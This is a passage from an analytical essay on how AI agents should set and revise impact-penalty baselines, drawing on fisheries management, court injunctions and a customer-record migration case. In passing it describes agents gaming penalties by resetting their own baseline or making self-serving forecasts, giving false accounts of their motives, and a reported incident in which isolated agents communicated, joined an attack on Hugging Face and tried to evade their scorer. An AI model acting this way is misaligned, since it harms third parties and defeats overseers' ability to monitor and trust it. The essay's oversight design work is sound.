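Finally, the researchers decide in advance what counts as good behaviour, and few people in these worlds have competing claims. Even in office tasks, people don't always agree on what an agent was allowed to do. For *Task Success Is Not Enough*, three outside reviewers judged a sample of the agents' changes. They reached a clear majority on 78 changes and agreed with the scorer on 72 of those, but they reached no clear majority on others.

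The same method could test the choice at the reservoir. A researcher would build two small worlds in which the water falls at the same rate, one with a published schedule for a dam repair and the other with a stuck valve. The agent should leave the scheduled drawdown alone but act on the leak from the stuck valve, such as by alerting the engineers or closing the valve. An agent with a penalty based only on the water level would fail one of the tests with any of the three baselines. To pass both, an agent would need to read the schedule or ask somebody.

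## Reviewing the baseline as time passes

An agent could read the repair schedule correctly on its first day and still be using the wrong baseline a year later. By then the engineers may have finished the repair, the town may have grown, and the farmers may have planted crops that need more water. If nobody has updated a fixed baseline, the agent counts all of these changes as damage. An inaction baseline also becomes outdated, because after a year it describes a reservoir that has gone twelve months without the agent or any replacement, although the engineers would have hired someone else long before then.

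Updating the baseline frequently avoids this, but it allows small losses to build up without any single comparison revealing them.

### Losing one per cent a day

Suppose the reservoir holds 10,000 fish, and the agent's water releases kill 1% of the remaining fish each day. If the fish don't breed in the meantime, the number left after *t* days is

*10,000 × 0.99<sup>t</sup>*

After 100 days, 3,660 fish remain, or about 37%. The stepwise inaction baseline starts each day from the fish still alive, so the measured loss is 1% every day. If the designer told the agent to stop whenever the measured loss exceeded 5%, the agent would never stop.

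If the penalty counts fish, the daily penalties do add up to the full 6,340. But the agent will continue as long as the reward for each release exceeds that day's penalty, which shrinks from 100 fish on the first day to 37 on the hundredth. A conservationist would want the penalty for killing 1% of the fish to grow as they become rarer.

An inaction baseline would show the whole loss. Krakovna and colleagues recommend measuring from the start because the stepwise baseline misses some delayed effects. Gradual losses are another reason to do so. But the forecast gets less reliable every month, so somebody still has to review it.

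### Shifting baselines in fisheries

People make the same mistake without any formula. Pauly (1995), in *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries*, argued that each generation of fisheries scientists treats the stocks it saw when its career began as normal. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. If a stock halves during each of three careers, only an eighth of the original is left, but none of the scientists has seen a loss of more than half.

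Since Pauly's short essay, researchers have compared people's beliefs with measurements. Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery*, studied a new town on the Songhua River in Harbin, China. Official records show 79 species of fish in the river in the 1970s, 56 in 1990, 34 in 2000 and 64 in 2020. The river therefore had 30 more species in 2020 than in 2000, but 15 fewer than in the 1970s.

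Gao and colleagues interviewed 42 residents, surveyed 1,018 people online, and checked their answers against records of habitat, water quality and fish. In most cases, direct contact with nature did not improve people's understanding of what had changed, though those who took more interest in nature or stayed longer on each visit tended to understand more. People can also overlook a recovery, which may weaken their support for further restoration.

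Official bodies can make the same error. According to *A shifting baseline theory of debates over potential lynx and wolf reintroductions*, a UK conservation committee in 2012 set restoration goals for the Dogger Bank, a protected area in the North Sea. The committee used data from the previous ten years, which left out two centuries of decline.

Even old written records may not provide a stable baseline. *Archival and palaeoenvironmental documentation of extreme climate events reveals generational amnesia* compares historical archives with natural records of past climate. The differences suggest that writers judged droughts and floods partly against the years just before them. An agent's log should therefore include the measured water level, such as 31.6 metres, and not just a description like "unusually low".

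A fixed baseline can shift in this way too. If the operator replaces the agent every six months, and each new version takes the state of the world on its first day as its baseline, each one will protect whatever the previous version left behind.

### When a lower target allows more fishing

Fisheries managers regularly have to decide whether to update a baseline, and they have studied the effects of doing so. Many set a target size for a stock and reduce the permitted rate of fishing when the stock falls below it. If the sea becomes less productive, they can keep the old target or lower it to a level the stock can still reach.

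Suppose a lake has a target of 50 tonnes of fish. When the stock is at or above the target, the managers allow 20% of it to be caught each year. Below the target, the rate falls in proportion to the stock. With 40 tonnes left, the rate is 16% and the catch is 6.4 tonnes. If the managers decide that the lake has changed and lower the target to 25 tonnes, the same 40 tonnes is above the target, so the rate returns to 20% and the catch rises to 8 tonnes. The managers have then responded to worse conditions by allowing more fishing.

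In *Unintended consequences of climate-adaptive fisheries management targets*, Szuwalski, Hollowed and colleagues (2023) used data from a database of more than 590 fished populations to compare updating fishing targets as the environment changes with leaving them alone. Their simulations raised or lowered the number of fish each environment could support by about half. For the declining populations, updating the targets produced 10% more catch but left 34% less fish in the sea. The growing populations ended up about the same either way.

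In a separate projection for snow crab in the Bering Sea, updating the targets raised the average catch by 19% between 2030 and 2040. From 2050, though, unchanged targets gave 10% more catch and left 28% more crab. Szuwalski and colleagues suggest unchanged targets as an initial default, but accept that these may no longer match what the stock can produce.

Other researchers are more favourable to updating the baseline. *Dynamic harvest control rules for fish stocks with time-varying productivity* (2026) compares policies for three stocks and finds that adaptive ones can protect fish better in poor periods and increase catches in good ones. The Australian fisheries research body FRDC points out that a fixed reference can cause overfishing when a stock becomes less productive and needlessly limit catches when it becomes more productive. So the case for keeping an old baseline depends on the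 stock and on how the fishing rule responds to changes in productivity.

In *Technical Guidance for Estimating Reference Points Used for Stock Status Determination*, Methot, Karp and colleagues (2025) advise US fisheries managers to presume that fishing caused a stock's decline. Anyone who wants to lower the target because the environment has changed must provide the evidence. They consider lowering the target by mistake generally worse than failing to lower it when the environment has changed, because the mistake reduces the recovery goal for a stock that could have recovered with less fishing.

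Methot and colleagues also outline a way to use two references. Managers would use present conditions to decide how far a stock can realistically recover, and a longer record to decide when to reduce fishing. In the example, the managers would accept 25 tonnes as the recovery goal but still restrict fishing whenever the lake held less than 50. Methot and colleagues say the approach is untried in practice and needs testing in simulations.

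### Orders that can change

An interim order is provisional, so a judge doesn't have to choose a baseline that will stay right until the trial. Bray explains that a court can modify or dissolve a preliminary injunction at any time before its final decision, and needs less reason to do so than it would for a permanent one. It can also refuse an injunction and grant one later. In an emergency, it can issue a temporary restraining order, sometimes without hearing the other side. In federal court, that order expires within 14 days unless the court extends it.

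Bray sees nothing special about 14 days. Very thin evidence might justify an order for one day, and slightly better evidence might justify ten days or a hundred. He objects to the usual practice of assessing a preliminary injunction once and leaving it in place until judgment, and thinks a court should plan to learn while the order is in force.

Some of that learning comes from the lawsuit, as the parties exchange documents and experts write their reports. Bray thinks this can change a judge's view of the law as well as the facts, because the central question in a case often shifts as the evidence develops. He recommends more injunctions with an end date, which gives the parties a reason to produce evidence promptly. The judge could also ask them to propose milestones for a review. At the reservoir, an order might stop the draining for 60 days and require the engineers to inspect the crack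 and report on it within that time.

A court can also learn from events outside the lawsuit. Before a new regulation takes effect, the judge has only the two sides' sharply conflicting predictions of its costs. Bray therefore favours a narrow injunction that protects the plaintiff but lets the government enforce the regulation against everyone else, so that the court can see the regulation's effects. The Supreme Court's order in the Idaho case took this form. Bray adds that a court learns little this way about an old policy, because its effects are usually known already.

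This argument works well for policies whose effects are mild or easy to reverse. It is weaker if the policy turns out to be illegal and has seriously harmed people outside the order while the court was learning about its effects. The comparison is also imperfect, because the people who sue are often the ones a policy would hurt most. And some policies can't be applied to only part of the population. For example, engineers can't drain a reservoir for some farmers and keep it full for others.

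### Early rulings that stick

What a judge learns while an order is in force helps only if the judge is willing to revise the decision. Lynch (2014), in *The Lock-In Effect of Preliminary Injunctions*, warns that people who revisit a decision tend to stay with it, especially if they have already committed resources to it that they can't recover. Suppose a judge refuses to stop the draining, and the farmers' orchards die. A later ruling for the farmers would imply that they lost their trees because of the refusal. Lynch argues that this gives the judge a strong motive to find that the first assessment was correct.

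His argument rests on a bias that psychologists and economists have found in decision-makers generally. Judges plausibly share it, but it would be hard to measure in their rulings, because a judge who decides the same way twice may have been right both times. Kavanaugh was worried about a different kind of lock-in, which comes from the Supreme Court's influence on other judges.

Lynch's remedy is to have the judge decide less at the start. The judge would ask whether the plaintiff has raised serious questions and then weigh the harms, rather than predict who will win. Bray supports a similar approach because a public prediction makes it harder for a judge to learn. He thinks the problem is worse when plaintiffs can choose a judge whose views they already know. Early appeals can help, since they bring in judges who did not make the first decision.

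Lock-in is a particular problem for Brooks, who thinks the real difference between a preliminary ruling and a final one is the chance to reconsider. If judges rarely reconsider, the option to reverse course is worth less than he assumes in his formula.

A mistake can also last without any bias on the judge's part. Kim (2026), in *Preliminary Injunctions, Settlement, and Error-Locking*, models how early rulings affect negotiations. A plaintiff who is wrongly refused an injunction has a weaker bargaining position and is more likely to settle on poor terms, so no trial corrects the error. A plaintiff who wrongly wins one tends to reject a settlement, so the case goes to trial, which corrects the error. In this model, wrongful refusals are therefore more likely to last than wrongful grants. At the reservoir, the farmers might settle for a small payment, and nobody would find out that they had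 been right.

### Resetting an agent's baseline

None of these sources on courts or fisheries proposes rules for updating an AI agent's baseline, so the rules here are inferences. The most important is that the agent should not be able to reset its own baseline. If it could, it might kill a tenth of the fish, declare the remaining stock normal, and avoid any further penalty. A named official should approve each reset, much as a court, not one of the parties, modifies an injunction. If the same official approved the previous baseline, it would help to have someone else review the decision because of lock-in.

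The official also needs a standard of evidence. The presumption used for fishing seems suitable here too: if the fish decline while the agent is working, the official should assume that the agent caused it until there is good evidence of another cause. Methot and colleagues list signs that the environment has changed, and most of them have a counterpart at the reservoir:

| Sign in a fishery | Counterpart at the reservoir |
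|---|---|
| Measurements show a consistent change in the environment | Rainfall has been low all year |
| Several stocks have changed together | Fish are also declining in nearby lakes that the agent doesn't control |
| The stock hardly responds to changes in fishing | The decline continues when the agent pauses its releases |
| There is good reason to think that the old conditions won't return soon | A river upstream has permanently changed course |

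This presumption will sometimes be wrong, and the agent will then hold back water it could safely have delivered. That mistake is usually easier to correct than the loss of a fish population, but perhaps not if the water supplies a hospital.

The timing of reviews should depend on how quickly things can go wrong. Methot and colleagues suggest averaging fish growth and fishing methods over about five years or one generation of the fish, whichever is longer, but they let a distinct event, such as a new rule on fishing gear, override the schedule. An agent can do damage much faster. If the fish declined by 1% a day, 7% would be gone after a week and 26% after a month, so a monthly review could catch the problem much too late. The official should also review the baseline after major events, such as the end of the dam repair. If a review is overdue, the agent could continue routine deliveries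 but ask before doing anything irreversible.

When the official approves a new baseline, the agent should keep the original beside it. Suppose the agent has to alert the official whenever either comparison shows a loss of more than 10%:

| Days elapsed | Fish left | Loss since the day before | Loss since the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9,044 | 1% | 9.6% |
| 11 | 8,953 | 1% | 10.5% |
| 30 | 7,397 | 1% | 26.0% |
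| 100 | 3,660 | 1% | 63.4% |

Comparing each day with the day before never triggers an alert, but comparing each day with the start triggers one on day 11, when almost nine tenths of the fish are still alive.

If the official reset the reference every month, this loss would still trigger an alert on day 11, but a slower one would not. If 0.1% of the fish died each day, the loss would be about 3% a month and would never reach the 10% limit before the next reset. After a year, 31% of the fish would be gone. The original reference would trigger an alert on day 106.

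A departure from the original baseline should trigger a review, not a penalty, because an agent penalized for every departure would go back to resisting all change. The official may have a good reason to accept the loss, such as a planned cull of an invasive species, and could record that reason and allow the fish population to fall by another 10% before the next alert. But after three such approvals only 73% of the fish would be left, so each alert should report the loss since the start as well as the loss since the last approval.

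## Choosing a baseline in a worked case, and where the comparison with courts fails

An official at the reservoir can review the agent's baseline every week or so and usually correct a poor choice in time. Some agents have to choose a good baseline almost immediately, as in the following invented case.

A company is moving 100,000 customer records from an old computer system to a new one. An agent takes over when 60,000 have moved. Another 10,000 move each day, and the company will shut down the old system in four days, when the last records arrive. The agent finds some garbled addresses in the new system and suspects that the transfer is corrupting 2% of the records. Its instructions are to finish the migration and change nothing else.

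### Stopping, continuing or asking for time

The agent could stop the copying, which would preserve the current state, but the company would then lose 40,000 records when the old system shut down. If the agent let the copying continue on its current trajectory, about 800 of those records would arrive corrupted, and nobody could repair them once the originals were gone. It could also ask the manager in charge of the migration to postpone the shutdown, and keep copying while it waits for an answer.

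If the same fault affected the records that moved before the agent arrived, about 1,200 of them are already corrupted. The company can repair these from the old system only until the shutdown.

| Option | Records missing after the shutdown | Records corrupted beyond repair |
|---|---|---|
| Stop copying | 40,000 | 1,200 |
| Keep to the schedule | 0 | 2,000 |
| Postpone the shutdown and keep copying | 0 | 0, if there is time to find and replace them |

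Stopping, the apparently cautious choice, prevents 800 corrupted records but leaves 40,000 missing. It makes sense only if a corrupted record does more than 50 times as much harm as a missing one. That might be true of a patient's medication dose that looks right but isn't, though probably not of a garbled address.

Each option also depends on different answers to the questions that judges and designers face:

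| Option | Purpose | Date | What counts as doing nothing | Review point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop copying | Keep the present state | Today | No more records move | None before the shutdown |
| Keep to the schedule | Carry out the owner's plan | The day the owner approved the plan | The copying and the shutdown both go ahead | After the shutdown, when repair is impossible |
| Ask for a postponement and keep copying | Keep repair possible | None, because the agent compares what each choice would make permanent | The copying goes ahead, and so does the shutdown unless the owner delays it | Before the shutdown, with time left to act |

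Copying a record leaves the original in place, so the shutdown is the only step that nobody can reverse. An agent that wants to protect later decisions should therefore try to delay the shutdown and not interfere with the copying.

The schedule is a well-established trajectory, since the owner committed to it and the records move at a steady rate. But nobody planned the corruption, so the agent can act on it while preserving the schedule. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) explains why a person would probably see this without further instructions. Someone paid only to move boxes would understand that the contract implicitly forbids knocking over a vase. A human contractor would likewise understand "move the records" to mean "move them intact".

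If the agent does nothing, the result depends on how the company set up the transfer. If a script sends each batch automatically, the copying continues. If the agent sends the batches itself, doing nothing loses 40,000 records. Penalizing every difference from that baseline would discourage the agent from saving them, so the designer should define the default as the approved schedule.

Before asking for a delay, the agent can test its suspicion by comparing 200 randomly chosen copies with their originals. If the transfer corrupts 2% of records, the chance of finding no corrupted copies is 0.98²⁰⁰, or about 1.8%. A clean sample would therefore be good evidence against the suspicion.

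If the sample confirms the fault, the agent should work out how much time the repair needs, because an owner can answer a request for a specific amount of time much more easily than a request for "more time". Once someone has fixed the transfer, recopying 2,000 corrupted records at 10,000 a day would take about five hours. But if the agent can't tell which records are corrupted, it has to recopy all 100,000, which would take ten days.

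The owner could also replace the shutdown date with a condition. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes how US regulators did this when they grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. They set no date for its return and required specified corrections to each aircraft before it flew again. Similarly, the old system could stay on until the copies match the originals. The owner should still set a final date, because a few mismatched records could otherwise keep the old system running for years.

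### If the owner cannot be reached

The agent may be able to delay the shutdown without asking, but the owner could have reasons for the date that the agent doesn't know about. The old system might have a security flaw, or its lease might be ending. According to *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), an agent that doesn't understand the consequences of its actions may exceed its implied authority without meaning to. In *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026) point out that the law of agency, which governs people who act for others, sometimes requires them to ask for clarification.

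Perez recounts that after a 2012 fire, California required oil refinery employers to let any employee recommend a shutdown and to let the qualified operator in charge of the unit order one. The company could usefully divide authority the same way, with the agent able to recommend a postponement and a named person able to order it. That person also needs a way to carry it out, which could be difficult if another firm hosts the old system and nobody there answers the phone at night.

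If the owner doesn't reply, the agent should keep copying, because each day's pause would leave 10,000 records behind to prevent about 200 corruptions. It should also contact the owner's deputy and the hosting firm. If its permissions allow, it might save a separate copy of the originals. This would make the shutdown much less dangerous, but the company may have promised not to store customers' data anywhere else.

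Suppose none of this works and the shutdown is an hour away. Brooks's option-value formula, which is based on how much of each choice would be irreversible instead of how much harm it would do, would favour a delay. If all of the shutdown's effects are permanent and only 5% of a delay's are, a 5% chance that the owner would want the delay is enough to justify it. But the formula is meant for a judge who already has authority, and using it doesn't give the agent any. Without permission to delay, the agent should finish the copying, leave a list of the suspect records and let the shutdown happen.

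The company could lose 2,000 records as a result, which is bad. But the alternative is an agent that overrides people's deadlines whenever its own estimates favour doing so, and those estimates could be wrong. The owner can avoid the problem by authorising the agent in advance to make one 24-hour postponement, and would be careless not to if the records were a hospital's.

### If somebody disputes the migration

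Now suppose a subsidiary objects that 5,000 of the remaining records belong to it and that the company has no right to send them to the new provider. Copying those records is no longer harmless, because disclosing them to the provider can't be undone.

The agent can leave these records until last. The other 35,000 take three and a half days, so the people in charge have until the middle of the fourth day to decide about them. Changing the order has almost no downside. If they still haven't decided by then, a postponement becomes more important, because copying the records would disclose them and leaving them behind would destroy them. The agent shouldn't try to settle who owns the records.

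If the subsidiary objects to the whole migration, a judge might look for the last uncontested status, when the old system was running and held all 100,000 records. Preserving that status would also require postponing the shutdown, although it would probably mean stopping the copying.

### Scholarship that compares courts with AI

Several scholars have drawn on law to guide AI systems. In *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, Caputo (2026) treats AI models as closely analogous to judges. Judges extend past cases to new ones, models extend patterns in their training data, and both need further guidance when several extensions fit equally well. *Law Informs Code* (2022) suggests that legal standards such as "reasonable" could fill gaps in an AI's instructions, as they do in contracts. Kolt and colleagues propose using legal institutions as a blueprint for making AI systems more reliable.

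Perez comes closest to discussing injunctions. He compares court orders with other ways of stopping something dangerous, such as the red button on an escalator or the staged shutdown of a chemical plant. He then asks who may stop an AI agent, what evidence they need and whose knowledge counts.

He asks how people can stop an agent, while a designer choosing a baseline decides how the agent restrains itself. Caputo's analogy is closer to the designer's problem, but a judge doesn't run the business in dispute. Applying either work to the choice of a baseline is therefore an inference, and its value depends on how much the differences between courts and agents matter.

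### An agent restrains itself

A judge acts when somebody asks, and the order binds somebody else. The migration agent has to notice the fault, decide what to do and then restrain itself. In a lawsuit, it would be more like the engineers at the gates than the judge. It may also have a stake in the result, since an agent rewarded for finishing on time benefits from finding no fault.

Comparing what each choice would make permanent still works, because the result depends on the records and not on who makes the comparison. But rules that rely on a neutral decision-maker are harder to apply to an AI. When a court leaves the merits to a judge's discretion, it trusts that the judge gains nothing from either answer.

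A company can address this by having one agent do the copying and a person or program with no reward for finishing decide on requests to stop it. An example from Perez supports having outside protection in case agents' own restraint fails. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another during a test found a way to communicate, and 700 of them joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack before it knew whose agents they were.

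Perez also warns that stopping an agent in one place may leave its activity running elsewhere. At the company, a person who could halt only the copying could cause the worst outcome, because the shutdown would still go ahead.

### Hearing the other side

Courts normally hear both sides before they grant a preliminary injunction, but an agent may hear only from the person who gave it the task. Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, an AI company, shows what the agent can miss. Amazon told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products could not use the Amazon store, but Perplexity's assistant later did so. According to the opinion on FindLaw, the dispute centered on Perplexity's decision not to send a signal that would have identified the assistant and let Amazon block it. Amazon sued in November 2025 and immediately asked for a preliminary injunction. An assistant that follows only its user's instructions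 has no reason to consider Amazon's objection.

An agent could copy how courts handle emergencies by briefly holding off on anything irreversible while it finds out who objects. It has an advantage over courts, because it could take only minutes to write to every department with records in the old system. By contrast, Bray thinks judges tend to neglect costs to people outside the lawsuit, partly because the parties write the arguments about the public interest.

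But collecting objections is easier than judging them. A department that dislikes the new system could exaggerate the danger, and the agent can't question the department's staff under oath. If the department objects, the agent should therefore ask the owner, but the department shouldn't have a veto.

### Reasons that people can check

Judges give reasons, which the losing side can then challenge. Kolt and colleagues argue that giving reasons partly makes up for the public's inability to supervise officials in real time, and that it might also help people oversee AI systems too complex to understand. They acknowledge that current methods of explaining a model's output are often unreliable. For example, the migration agent might report that it kept copying to save 40,000 records, when it actually did so because its training had rewarded it for finishing.

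This is a serious weakness, but the agent's reasons are still useful if they include facts that someone else can check. Before acting, the agent could record its baseline, its forecast, the 200 records it sampled and the step it considers irreversible. The owner could then check those 200 records without trusting the agent's account of its motives. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) similarly recommends that people affected by decisions made with AI receive an explanation that connects the result to listed factors, and that they be able to get a prompt and impartial reconsideration.

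### A bond for an agent

Federal rules require a plaintiff who obtains a preliminary injunction to provide security, which can compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Bray notes that courts often ignore this requirement, but the idea is sensible because someone who asks for caution should bear some of its cost.

An agent has no money to put up as a bond, but the owner could give it a budget. Suppose each extra day of the old system costs $2,000 and the owner allows $4,000 for delays. The agent could then delay for two days without asking and would need approval for a third, which also settles part of the question of authority. However, the budget works like a bond only if spending it lowers the agent's reward. Otherwise, the agent might as well use all of it every time.

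A budget can't compensate a customer whose record disappears. A court's bond has a similar limit, because injunctions are meant to prevent losses that money compensates for poorly.

### Appeals before it is too late

The parties can appeal a preliminary injunction immediately, and Bray explains that an early mistake could otherwise affect the entire case. An appeal against the agent's decision would usually come too late, because wiping a disk might take only a few minutes. The company could allow time for an appeal by requiring twelve hours' notice before anyone erases the old system.

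Review can also correct a stop that goes too far. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, the US government halted deepwater drilling for six months. As Perez recounts, a judge blocked this "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that failed. The government then issued a second order with the same effect. Rigs left the Gulf of Mexico and two drilling companies later went bankrupt, so the court victory did not undo the losses. The same criticism would apply to an agent that stopped the entire migration when only records with accented letters were affected. It should hold back those records and copy the rest.

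One advantage of agents over judges is that a developer can rerun an agent's decision on the same facts with a different forecast or baseline. If a small change in the forecast makes the agent stop copying, the decision depends too much on the forecast to leave to the agent.

### When no judgment follows

An injunction is provisional because the court expects to decide the case later. Turner and colleagues' result about keeping options open similarly assumes that a human eventually reveals the true objective. But it is possible that no one will ever review the agent's choice. If the agent gets a postponement with no end date, and the owner then changes jobs, the company could keep paying for both systems indefinitely.

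Perez offers some evidence that people often fail to step in. He had two language models classify reports from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of harms involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. The database probably leaves out many cases in which someone intervened in time, so the true rate of failure may be lower. Even so, an agent shouldn't assume that a person will eventually correct its choice.

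A party to a lawsuit knows that there is a dispute and can press for a decision, while the customers whose records disappear may never learn that anyone had a choice. This difference remains even though lawsuits also often end without a judgment. Many settle, and in the ballroom case the building may be finished before the courts decide whether it was legal.

Reversible steps are still useful, but they need an end date and a rule for what happens if nobody decides. For example, the owner could say at the start that the old system will shut down after one 24-hour delay and that its disks will then go into locked storage for 90 days. The company would stop paying to run the system but could still recover a record.

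### Forecasts that favour the forecaster

The most troubling difference is that an agent with a moving baseline may also predict that baseline. Suppose the designer penalizes the agent for any corruption beyond what would have happened without it. Exactly 800 of the last 40,000 records arrive corrupted. The agent's apparent effect then depends on the forecast:

| Forecast corruption rate without the agent | Corrupted records in the forecast | Apparent effect of the agent |
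|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 200 | 600 more corrupted records |
| 2% | 800 | None |
| 3% | 1,200 | 400 fewer corrupted records |

An agent that predicts 3% seems to have improved the migration, although the records are the same in every row. As in the reservoir case, training could produce such a forecast without any dishonesty on the agent's part.

Parties to a lawsuit make self-serving forecasts too. Bray describes expert evidence about a new regulation as "two competing parades of horribles", but the judge hears both. An agent that makes its own forecast has no opponent, and it may be able to interfere with the evidence. Perez draws a contrast with the Volkswagen scandal, in which managers and engineers programmed cars to cheat on emissions tests. During the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents themselves tried to evade the automated scorer that graded them.

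The simplest protection is to measure the baseline before the agent takes over. The company could run the existing script on 1,000 random records and count the errors. If it found 20, a forecast of 0.5% would be very hard to defend, though ruling out 3% would take a larger sample. This works for a script, which behaves the same way each time, but much less well for people, who may change what they do once they know an agent is in charge.

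Where measurement isn't possible, the designer could have a second model argue that the forecast is too generous, as an opposing lawyer would, though two models with similar training might share mistakes. The designer could also judge the agent by the most demanding plausible forecast, which here would be 0.5%. But the agent would then be penalized for 600 corrupted records it may not have caused, and it would have a reason to avoid any project that was already in trouble.

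Courts and opposing lawyers rarely get to check a forecast more than once, but an agent may make thousands of forecasts. If checks on days without the agent show that its forecasting errors consistently favour it, the company can stop relying on its forecasts.

The agent's predictions about people need the same care. It might estimate a 95% chance that the owner would approve a postponement and treat the estimate as approval. That estimate could be biased for the same reasons as any other forecast. While the owner is available, the agent can ask instead.
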